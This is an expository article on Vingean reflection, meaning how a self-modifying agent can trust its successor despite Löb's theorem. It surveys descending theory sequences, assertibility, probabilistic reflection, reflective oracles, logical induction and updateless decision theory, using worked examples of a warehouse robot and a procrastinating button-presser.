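Fallenstein and Kumar extended their work on higher-order logic to model polymorphism, a technique intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. It requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which is a stronger assumption than a single level of reflection needs.

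### An endless sequence of sound theories

The most promising repair, according to Fallenstein and Soares, is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next about a limited class of statements. Fallenstein wrote up this result, joint work with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in 2013. The statements have the form "for all l, ψ(k, l)", where ψ is decidable, meaning that a program can check whether it is true for any given k and l. For example, k might be the number of an action and l a number of time steps.

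"The AI has not destroyed the world by time l" is decidable if a program can compute how the environment develops, because we can run the program for l steps and check. The statement that this holds for all l therefore has the right form, and if it is false, a check at some particular time will refute it. "Some agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form. Even if no agent has pressed the button after a million steps, one might press it on the next, so no amount of checking can refute the statement.

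A theory only needs to be consistent to be trusted about statements of the first kind. Suppose a theory proves that ψ holds for all l, but ψ fails at l = 12. Because the theory contains arithmetic, it also proves that ψ fails at 12, so it is inconsistent. Each theory in the sequence therefore only has to prove that the next one is consistent.

We can build such a sequence from a ladder whose starting height depends on an event that never happens. Let A₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later theory Aₖ₊₁ add to Aₖ the axiom that Aₖ is consistent. Now imagine a numbered list of all proofs in ZFC, and let m be the number of the first one that ends in 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such m. For each n, let Uₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom

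if m exists, then A₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, this axiom is true because its "if" part is false, so every Uₙ is sound. To see that U₅ proves U₆ consistent, we can follow the argument inside U₅:

1. Check the first six proofs on the list. None ends in 0 = 1, so if m exists, it is greater than 6.
2. Suppose m exists and is, say, 1,000. Peano arithmetic can confirm this by checking the list, so U₆ amounts to Peano arithmetic plus "A₉₉₄ is consistent". All of this is contained in A₉₉₅, which is consistent by the axiom of U₅. So U₆ is consistent.
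3. Suppose m does not exist. Then ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of U₆, so a contradiction in U₆ would also be a contradiction in ZFC. Again U₆ is consistent.

If m were 1,000, the agents would be using an ordinary descending sequence of theories and would reach the end after about a thousand steps. Since there is no m, they never reach it. Each theory is weaker than the one before, but they all include all of Peano arithmetic.

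Logicians had already studied such sequences. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smorynski and Robert Solovay with independently proving that such sequences exist. It also shows that the theories are inconsistent if a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that each one proves the next consistent. In the example, each Uₙ checks a little more of the list of ZFC proofs, but a single proof covering every n would have to show that no proof on the list reaches a contradiction. So an agent can justify its own successor but cannot verify the whole sequence of successors in advance.

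This limit also shows why we can't just define each theory to contain the soundness schema for the next. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that a circular definition of this kind picks out exactly one sequence of theories. But those theories can still be inconsistent. If the definition contains nothing else, a weak theory can prove that each theory in the sequence contains the soundness schema for the next, and every theory in the sequence is then inconsistent.

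Trust can extend somewhat further than it does in Fallenstein's sequence. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes an endless computable sequence of theories in which each correctly proves that the next makes no false claim of the form "there is an l such that ψ(l)". It also reports that no program can list such a sequence for claims of the form "there is a k such that, for all l, ψ(k, l)". The procrastination paradox involves a claim of this second form if the agents in the button story can search for proofs without limit. An agent presses only if no proof justifies waiting, so "some agent presses" means that there is an agent k such that, for every proof l, l does not justify waiting for agent k.

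The theories in these sequences are also rather strange. Nobody would adopt U₅ for any other purpose, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone can define such a sequence using only natural theories. Their strangeness matters less for an agent than for a mathematician, provided the designers have good reason to believe the theories are sound.

### Fitting expected utility to the sequence

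Fallenstein's result covers a promise never to destroy the world, but the suggester has to prove a comparison of expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares make the comparison fit by splitting utility into time steps. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, received at step t after observation o and action a. Let γₜ be the weight given to that step, with weights that add up to a finite total. The new target theorem is

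Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, π_fb(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps. No finite calculation can add up infinitely many terms one by one, so they replace this with an equivalent statement. For all M and N,

Σ₍ₜ≤M₎ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) + Σ₍ₜ>M₎ γₜ ≥ Σ₍ₜ≤N₎ γₜ · EU(o, π_fb(o), t).

The left side assigns the proposed action the maximum score for every step after M, so it is the most the action could be worth given what happens through step M. The right side assigns the fallback zero for every step after N, so it is the least the fallback could be worth. If the proposed action is worse than the fallback, the left side will be smaller than the right for large enough values of M and N.

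For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The fallback gives 0.6 at every step, and the proposed action gives 0.8 at the first step and nothing afterwards.

| Steps examined | Most the proposed action could be worth | Least the fallback could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.4625 | 0.5625 |

After four steps, the proposed action can no longer catch up. A program can make each of these comparisons if the utilities, the weights and the total of the weights are computable rational numbers. The statement then has the form "for all M and N, something decidable", so an agent that uses Uₙ can trust a successor that proves the statement in Uₙ₊₁. Fallenstein and Soares report that this leads to a result like that of their original argument for installing a successor, but omit the details for lack of space.

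This repair passes both tests, because the agents can keep rewriting themselves and their theories never prove that a worse action is better. But it requires more of the world model. The original design needed only a definition of expected utility, while this one needs a utility that a program could compute, at least in principle. The agent also has to discount the future, which does not suit every goal.

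### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes changing what an agent needs to prove before it acts. One of the motivating problems doesn't involve a successor. Suppose the robot has an assistant program that searches for proofs in the robot's own theory and reports that it has proved the loading bay safe. The robot now knows that its theory proves this, but it cannot infer that the loading bay is safe. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

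We could let the robot act on "my theory proves φ" whenever it would act on φ. Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough. The robot might prove "either φ is true or my theory proves φ" without being able to prove either half. Or it might know that its theory proves "the loading bay is safe on day n" for each n, but need the single statement that the loading bay is safe every day.

No consistent theory of this kind can always go from proving that it proves a statement for each day to proving that the statement holds for every day. Let φ(n) be "proof number n in this theory does not end in 0 = 1". The theory can show that it proves φ(n) for each n, because a calculation confirms φ(n) if it is true, and if it is false, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then conclude that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent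 theory of this kind can do.

Weaver adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. If φ holds, then φ is assertible. If φ(n) is assertible for each n, then "φ(n) for every n" is assertible too. But Weaver leaves out the rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", and does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

Every true sentence is assertible, but a self-referring sentence shows why the converse cannot also hold. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If every assertible sentence were true, then L, being false, could not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would be both true and false.

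With these rules, a theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. It can also prove that its consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent. If the arithmetic that the theory starts from is sound, the theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or even that such a statement is assertible. It is not enough for the starting arithmetic to be consistent. If we start from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

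Weaver then lets the robot act on "φ is assertible" whenever it could act on φ. This deals with the assistant and both harder cases.

Delegating actions also requires counting layers of assertibility. "φ is assertible" has one layer, and "it is assertible that φ is assertible" has two. Agent 1 may act if it proves that its action will make success assertible to κ₁ layers, and agent 2 needs κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act only if agent 2 proves that its own action makes success assertible to κ₂ layers. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, which adds one layer, so agent 1 has the κ₁ layers it needs. Every later agent can reason in the same way, using the same theory. The κ's decrease by one with each successor, forming the endless countdown that makes this solution nonstandard.

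The proposal lets agents rewrite themselves indefinitely, but it does not prevent endless delay. Suppose each agent can press a button or leave it to the next agent. Agent 2 will either press it or have a proof that waiting makes "someone presses the button" assertible to κ₂ layers. Either way, agent 1 has the κ₁ layers it needs to wait, so it may wait, and so may every agent after it. The agents have proved only that "someone presses the button" is assertible to some unspecified number of layers, which is consistent with the button never being pressed.

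Weaver also mentions a more cautious arrangement, in which the second agent may only prove theorems and the first agent takes all the actions. A machine that rewrites itself could follow this arrangement by leaving unchanged the code that decides what to do with proofs, while improving its search for them any number of times.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe agents with logics in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "the theory proves". Löb's theorem applies to these logics too if they allow self-referring sentences and satisfy the three provability conditions. For knowledge, condition 1 means that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Condition 2 means that if the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ. Condition 3, called positive introspection, means that if the agent knows φ,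 it knows that it knows φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that the best-known logics of this kind fail for agents that can think about self-referring sentences, as people can. S4, a logic of knowledge, includes positive introspection and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. By condition 1, the agent knows every instance of that axiom, so it knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, it then knows every sentence, including 0 = 1. S5 replaces positive introspection with negative introspection, under which an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Together with the truth axiom, this implies positive introspection, so S5 fails in the same way.

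KD45 is a logic of belief, and beliefs can be false, so it has no truth axiom. It requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction. But the agent also believes that it meets this requirement, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

The paper proposes two replacement logics. Both give up condition 3, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. They must also drop negative introspection, because it would bring condition 3 back. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The second requires only that the agent's knowledge leave this possibility open. Both keep the axioms that known sentences are true and that the agent's beliefs do not contradict one another.

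Giving up condition 3 blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but it does not make these logics safe from contradiction. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true by the truth axiom, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D, which makes D true. The logic has proved D, so by condition 1 the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This argument never uses condition 3. Richard Montague published a theorem along these lines in 1963. The paper establishes safety with small diagrams of possible worlds in which Löb's theorem fails, but no such diagram that satisfies the truth axiom can contain a sentence like D. The repaired logics would therefore have to weaken the truth axiom or condition 1 as well, at least for self-referring sentences.

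It is also unclear how the robot could use such a logic. It can't drop condition 3 while it relies on proofs, because the condition holds for any theory that can check its own proofs. If it relied on knowledge instead, the truth axiom would let it trust whatever its successor knew. But a verifier can check only whether the successor has a proof, not whether it has knowledge. The paper does not address either of the two tests, rewriting and endless delay.

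An agent could give up a different piece of self-knowledge. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, shows that, given some mild further axioms, a theory cannot be true if it asserts its own truth and specifies the exact program that generates it. He constructs families of true theories that narrowly avoid this combination. A true theory might therefore be able to assert its own truth if it does not specify exactly which program generates it. This would be a difficulty for the robot, because it begins its argument by reading the successor's code to find out which theory the successor uses.

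### Holding the belief outside the theory

Some people accept Löb's theorem but deny that it creates an obstacle, so they think none of this machinery is necessary. They argue that any agent that acts on proofs already assumes its theorems are true of the world. This assumption is about how the symbols relate to the world, so it does not belong among the theorems and needs no proof. The agent can apply it to anyone's proofs in the same theory, including its successor's.

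This is a fair description of how mathematicians treat ZFC, but it does not specify how the robot would behave differently. If the belief in soundness does not affect the robot's decisions, the robot stays on the charger as before. If it does affect them, the robot is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". As on the first rung of the ladder, it can then trust a successor that uses T but not one that uses the stronger theory.

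The defence is that the parent can trust the successor without the successor holding any belief outside T. Both agents accept only proofs in T, and the belief that T is sound is needed only when they apply a finished proof to the world. On this view, a definition of trust that prevents an agent from trusting itself must be a bad one, and whether a successor will act properly on its proofs is a separate problem.

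In the suggester–verifier model, however, the two problems are hard to separate. The verifier accepts only proofs in T, and those proofs cannot use an assumption that the robot holds outside T. If we let the verifier also accept a proof that the target theorem is provable, the successor's verifier would accept such proofs too. The parent would then know only that the successor's action is provably provable to be safe, and its own verifier would have to accept that as well. Each generation would need one more layer than its successor, as in Weaver's countdown.

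## Replacing proof with probability

An agent could act on probabilities instead of proofs. The warehouse robot might install its new route planner once it was, say, 95% sure that doing so was at least as good as staying on the charger. Löb's theorem is about proof, so it does not apply directly to such an agent. In 2013, after a MIRI workshop, Stuart Armstrong worked out what happens to Löb's argument if "φ has a proof" becomes "the agent gives φ a high probability".

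Let P(φ) be the probability the agent assigns to φ. Suppose the agent can prove that if P(φ) is at least 0.85, then φ is true. To copy Löb's argument, we need a self-referring sentence L that is equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 0.90, then φ". The difficulty is the third provability condition, under which a theory that proves φ can also prove that it proves φ. The probabilistic version of this condition needs a small margin. If P(L) is at least 0.91, the agent can be practically certain that P(L) is at least 0.90, but not that it is at least 0.91.

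With this margin, the argument shows that if P(L) is at least 0.91, then φ is true. But L is the same statement with 0.90 in place of 0.91, so the agent has not proved L, and the argument stops. A smaller margin lowers the threshold to 0.901 or 0.9001, but never to 0.90.

This shows only that Löb's proof fails, and another proof might have worked. Armstrong therefore added a counterexample. The agent can prove that 0 is not 1, and it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.5. It can then prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.90, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work for provability, because a consistent theory cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

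The argument that ruled out trust no longer applies, but the agent still has no reason to trust its successor. The conditional in the counterexample is true only because the agent gives 0 = 1 a low probability. The robot has to know what follows when its successor gives a high probability to "the loading bay is safe", and that depends on how the successor arrives at its probabilities. The counterexample also assumes that some assignment of probabilities has all the properties the counterexample uses.

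### Being almost right about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in a 2013 draft that an agent can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. They began with a theorem Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which says that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". One standard response is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false. In the excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four object that the second approach also leaves many ordinary, useful statements undefined. They argue that giving such sentences probabilities between 0 and 1 loses very little, since most meaningful claims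 are uncertain anyway.

The agent starts from a theory such as ZFC and assigns each sentence φ a probability P(φ). These probabilities are coherent, meaning that the possible worlds in which the theory's axioms hold can be given weights so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. The language also has a symbol for P, so the agent can give probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

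Ideally, the agent would be exactly right about its own probabilities. For any rational numbers a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if the agent were certain that it did. But *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an explanation of the draft, gives a sentence for which this is impossible. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the agent is certain of that, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the "only if" direction P(G) is less than 1. Both cases end in contradiction.

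Christiano and his co-authors keep one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent with P(φ) = 0.70 is then certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the value is exactly 0.70.

Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5". If P(H) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that and so certain that H was false, which would make P(H) zero. If P(H) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain that H was true, which would make P(H) 1. So P(H) must be exactly 0.5. The agent is then certain that P(H) is extremely close to 0.5 and gives even odds to its being below 0.5, which is consistent with P(H) = 0.5.

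The earlier sentence G gets probability 1. The agent is therefore certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false. But it is also certain that P(G) is greater than 0.999, 0.9999, and so on, which makes its error smaller than any positive fraction.

To show that such an agent is possible, the draft considers every coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to the theory's axioms. For each candidate P, it collects the assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) is between a and b". Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own collection, and so gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about its own probabilities. The proof does not give a program for finding that assignment. When Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he warned that it did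 not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Doing so would take a version that a computer could run and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it.

The agent also can't know in general that it is right about itself. It is certain of each true statement about the range in which one of its probabilities falls, but the robot's argument for installing a successor needs a single statement that covers every case. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle must give zero probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a general version of the principle. The result came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on agents that would start with a small probability for this claim and learn to rely on it more. That plan fails because ordinary updating on evidence cannot raise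 a probability of zero.

### Waiting with 99% confidence

As Fallenstein and Soares report, Fallenstein found in 2014 that the button problem returns in this system.

A version with a threshold shows how the problem arises. Agent n acts at step n, and all the agents use the same probabilities. Each agent waits if it is at least 99% sure that a later agent will press the button. Otherwise, it presses the button itself. Let Later(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button.

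1. Suppose P(Later(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. If anyone presses after agent n + 1, then someone presses after agent n. So P(Later(n + 1)) is no higher than P(Later(n)), and is also below 0.99.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(Later(n + 1)) is below 0.99.
4. They know the rule that agent n + 1 follows, so they are certain that it will press the button.
5. They are therefore certain of Later(n), which contradicts line 1.

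So P(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every agent waits. No agent ever presses the button, although each is at least 99% sure that a later one will. The tiny error that kept the liar sentence from causing a contradiction makes no difference here, because line 3 needs only a statement about a range. A higher threshold doesn't help either, since the same argument works for 0.999999.

### Reflective oracles

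A related construction gives agents access to a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether a given program will ever stop. A reflective oracle takes a rational number p and a program that can make random choices, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle.

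Self-reference causes no contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the query's threshold, p. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Neither a fixed "yes" nor a fixed "no" can be correct. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

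Two agents can model each other in the same way. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails, and Anna wins if the coins match while Ben wins if they differ. Anna asks the oracle whether Ben will show heads with probability above 0.5, and shows heads if the answer is "yes". Ben asks the same about Anna and shows tails if the answer is "yes". If either player favoured one side, the other's response would make that choice a mistake, so the only consistent result is that both show heads half the time. This is also the standard solution in game theory. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to define a class of environments that contain other agents. If all the agents learn by a method that includes enough random exploration, they converge to strategies where none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone.

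These agents can put off pressing the button too. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Bᵢ is the probability that agent i or a later agent presses. Agent i asks the oracle whether Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1. If it is, the agent must press, and otherwise it may do anything. If some Bᵢ were below 1, then Bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would be certain to press and Bᵢ would be 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore assign 1 to every Bᵢ. But then no particular agent is required to press, so the oracle can consistently predict a press that never happens.

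In the discussion of that post, one reader found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely. The reply was that people see at once that someone has to press the button, so a system that fails to conclude this has not captured how people reason. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals that sufficiently late actions affect very little. This would exclude the goal of pressing the button eventually, no matter how late, much as discounting does.

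Reflective oracles have a more basic limitation as a model of Vingean reflection. An agent with such an oracle can predict what its successor will do after any observation, however long the successor would take to decide. A real agent has to trust its successor without being able to predict everything it will do.

### Prices for logical sentences

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction, a theory for reasoners without an oracle. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. The theory describes logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory leaves out.

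The theory treats the probabilities as market prices. On each day n, the inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.60 corresponds to a probability of 60%. Imaginary traders buy and sell shares at these prices. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader can make unlimited profits if its strategy runs in polynomial time and its possible losses have a fixed limit. Polynomial time means the computation needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

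Suppose each day the market includes a new sentence stating that some distant decimal digit of π is 7. Nobody has had time to compute these digits, and no efficient method predicts them better than guessing. If the inductor kept pricing such sentences at $0.30, a trader could sell one share each day. About one sentence in ten would turn out true, so the trader would pay out $0.10 per share on average and keep $0.20. Over time, the profit would grow without limit. The prices therefore have to settle near $0.10 until the inductor has time to compute the digits.

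The criterion resembles the older requirement to avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers and economists use that requirement to support the laws of probability. But avoiding every Dutch book involving logical sentences would require logical omniscience. The new criterion requires the inductor to avoid only losses that a trader with limited computing power could inflict repeatedly. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion but is far too slow for practical use.

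### Deferring to a later estimate

If it were predictable today that the inductor's price for φ would probably rise with more computation, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. The inductor's current prices must therefore take its expected future prices into account, even though it can't yet do the later computation. By the self-trust theorem, roughly, the inductor should now give φ a probability of at least about p, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p.

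In symbols, let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day n, and let f(n) be the later day. The theorem states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Wₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Wₙ].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Wₙ is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at or below pₙ, and rises steadily to 1 as the price moves a short distance above pₙ. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". The theorem holds for any sequence of sentences and thresholds that a program can generate efficiently.

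Wₙ rises gradually for the same reason that Christiano and his co-authors allowed a small error. With a sharp threshold, an arbitrarily small change in price could switch a sentence such as "the inductor's later price for this sentence will be below 0.5" from true to false.

For example, suppose φ states that the new planner finds the shortest route for every possible arrangement of blocked aisles in the warehouse. This is a mathematical question about a program and a map, but it takes a long time to check. On day 100, the inductor gives φ a probability of 0.60. It assigns a probability of 0.75 to finding encouraging partial results by day 200, which would raise φ's price to 0.80, and 0.25 to finding a counterexample by then, which would lower the price to 0. Its expected later price is therefore 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, the same as today's.

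Set the threshold p at 0.70, and let W reach 1 when the later price is 0.75. W is then 1 if the later price is 0.80 and 0 if the later price is 0, so its expected value is 0.75. The right side of the inequality is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The left side is today's value of a bet that pays $1 if φ is true and the later price is 0.80. If the inductor defers fully to its later estimate, the bet is worth 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, which is more than 0.525.

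Suppose instead that the inductor priced this bet at only 0.45. It would then give φ a probability of 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, even assuming that further work will raise its estimate to 0.80. A trader could buy the bet for $0.45. Three times in four, the price of φ would rise to $0.80 by day 200, and the trader could lock in the gain by selling shares in φ. The average return would be $0.60, for a profit of $0.15. The inductor would lose little from one such mistake, but a trader could exploit the same mistake in a long series of similar sentences, so the inductor must eventually stop making it.

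Philosophers had already discussed a similar rule for ideal reasoners. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* recounts that Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 as a requirement of rationality: if you suppose your later probability for a claim will be r, your present probability for it should also be r. The self-trust theorem proves an approximate version for a program that can actually be run, and covers changes of mind that come from further thought alone.

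The inductor thus trusts estimates that it has not yet worked out, as Vingean reflection requires. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the inductor does not prove that its later estimates are correct. But the theorem that establishes this trust applies only in the long run and does not specify how soon the error becomes small, so it gives no guarantee about the robot's decision on any particular night.

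### From later beliefs to later actions

Trusting a successor's beliefs is not enough to justify letting it act. Suppose the robot's later version will choose between the loading bay and the slow route. It correctly values the loading bay at 0.60, but it values the slow route at 0.20 when the true value is 0.80. It will always choose the loading bay, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. Today's robot may well share the mistaken estimate, and then the two versions will agree and both choose badly. The traders do not help, because a bet on what would have happened on the slow route may never pay out.

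Researchers have nevertheless proved a limited tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction. At each turn the agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1, and a known function assigns a utility to the whole infinite sequence of actions. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility. The function must be continuous, so sufficiently late actions make very little difference to the utility. This excludes the goal of pressing the button at any time, since a first press after a million steps would still change failure into success.

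The theorem compares the agent with another rule, X, for choosing actions, which can be a repeating pattern or anything else that a program can compute efficiently in advance. For any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects no significant gain from handing those steps to X. Later actions matter less and less, so the theorem measures the gain relative to how much the current choice can still affect the utility. Otherwise every gain would shrink to zero and the result would be trivial.

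The proof is by induction on the number of steps for which X chooses. For a single step, the agent picks the action it expects to be better, so it cannot expect X to do better. Now suppose the agent expects no gain from letting X choose for three steps, and consider a fourth. After X's first three choices, the later agent would expect its own fourth choice to be at least as good as X's. Today's agent defers to that later expectation, so it expects four steps of X to be no better than three, and therefore no better than none.

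This argument relies on the strong assumption that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever action I choose" as from the particular action it does choose, even when it imagines that some of its past actions were different. The assumption fails in an environment that predicts which of two actions the agent will choose and rewards only the other. The agent cannot predict its own choice there, so it gives each action about an even chance of being the rewarded one and values each at about 0.5. But it knows that whichever action it takes will earn nothing, so it values "whatever I choose" at 0. Such an agent would have a reason to change its decision rule.

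The theorem's main limitation for Vingean reflection is that it does not cover a successor more capable than the agent. The proof replaces "what X does" with a list of particular actions, so X must be a rule whose actions the agent can work out beforehand. This excludes a new route planner whose choices depend on its own future estimates, and one that responds to an environment too complicated to simulate.

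The fixed number of steps causes a different problem, because the proof does not show that the agent can trust a plan that gets longer with time. The agent's trust in its next step improves, but the plan keeps adding steps, and the trust may not improve fast enough to cover them all. An account of the theorem's obstacles compares the agent to a swimmer heading for an island that keeps moving away. She would reach it if she kept swimming, but she has to trust that she will do so at every later stroke. Even if she were 99.9% sure of each stroke, and the doubts were independent, she would be only about 37% sure of completing a thousand.

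Forgetting can also weaken a robot's reason to defer to its later self. The inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about all of mathematics, so it needs a record of its past actions to identify the sentence that describes its own situation. Suppose the robot hands control to X for a while and later deletes the log. Its later self might assume it had made X's choices itself, and misjudge its situation. The current robot, which still has the information, would then have no reason to adopt the later estimate.

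Treating utility as a known function of the actions also lets the agent calculate what any sequence of actions would have yielded, without dividing by small probabilities. An agent could instead estimate a plan's value by supposing that it will carry the plan out. But a plan of twenty choices between two actions might have a probability of about one in a million, and finding the expected utility would mean dividing by that number. An error of one ten-millionth before the division would become an error of about 0.1 in the result. Assuming a known function avoids this problem but leaves out environments that respond to predictions of what the agent will do. Those environments are a central concern in the search for tiling theorems for updateless agents, which choose a whole policy in advance.

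## When an expected-utility agent will keep its own decision rule

A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not replace it when given the chance. Whether a theory is reflectively consistent depends on the rewrites available to the agent and on its environment. Demski and colleagues describe the same idea as trust, where an agent making one decision trusts the agent making a later one if it could modify the later agent but would not.

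Some decision rules give an agent reason to replace them. Suppose an agent values a reward by dividing the amount by the number of weeks it has to wait. To this agent, $100 in one week is worth 100 and $190 in two weeks is worth 95, so it takes the $100. A year earlier, the two rewards were 53 and 54 weeks away and worth about 1.9 and 3.5, so the agent would have chosen the $190. If it could have rewritten itself then, it would have made its later self wait. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that exponential discounting avoids this conflict, because it takes off the same percentage for every week of delay. But an agent that discounts exponentially can still disagree with its later self, because the later self will have learned something new.

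### A coin toss that makes an agent rewrite itself

Vladimir Nesov posed the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all of this.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth, on average,

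½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now suppose the coin has landed tails. An agent that updates on this gives tails a probability of 1. Paying would cost it $100 and bring it nothing, since Omega pays out only on heads, so the agent refuses.

If this agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would install a program that pays on tails, and it would spend any amount below $4,950 to do so. Its decision rule is therefore not reflectively consistent. The agent knows exactly what its later self will do and would prefer something else. This failure does not involve Löb's theorem or any doubt about the later self's competence.

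The two best-known decision theories both fail here, but at different points. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory judges it by what one would expect after learning that the agent took it. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. According to LessWrong's entry, a causal agent would commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment would change what the scan finds. After the scan it would refuse, even if it had not yet seen the coin. An evidential agent would still commit after the scan if it takes its own choice as evidence of what Omega's copy will do, but it refuses once it has seen tails. Either agent might pay on tails if it suspected it was the copy, since its payment would then earn the real agent $10,000.

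### Choosing by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent does not update before it chooses. It looks for the response to its present observation that has the highest expected utility according to its prior, meaning the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Write E(o ↦ a) for the expected utility, by the prior, on the supposition that the agent responds to observation o with action a. The rule is then

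π(o) = the action a for which E(o ↦ a) is highest.

In Omega's game, E(tails ↦ pay) is 4,950 and E(tails ↦ refuse) is 0, so the agent pays. It already does what it would have committed to, so it has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

The same rule leads an agent to carry out some threats even at a loss to itself. In an example from LessWrong's entry, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose she would lose 20 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge. If Bob would steal from a forgiving Alice nine times in ten but from a vengeful one only one time in fifty, she loses 18 on average by being forgiving and 1.4 by being vengeful. A UDT agent in Alice's place takes revenge in the rare case where Bob steals, although by then revenge only adds to its losses.

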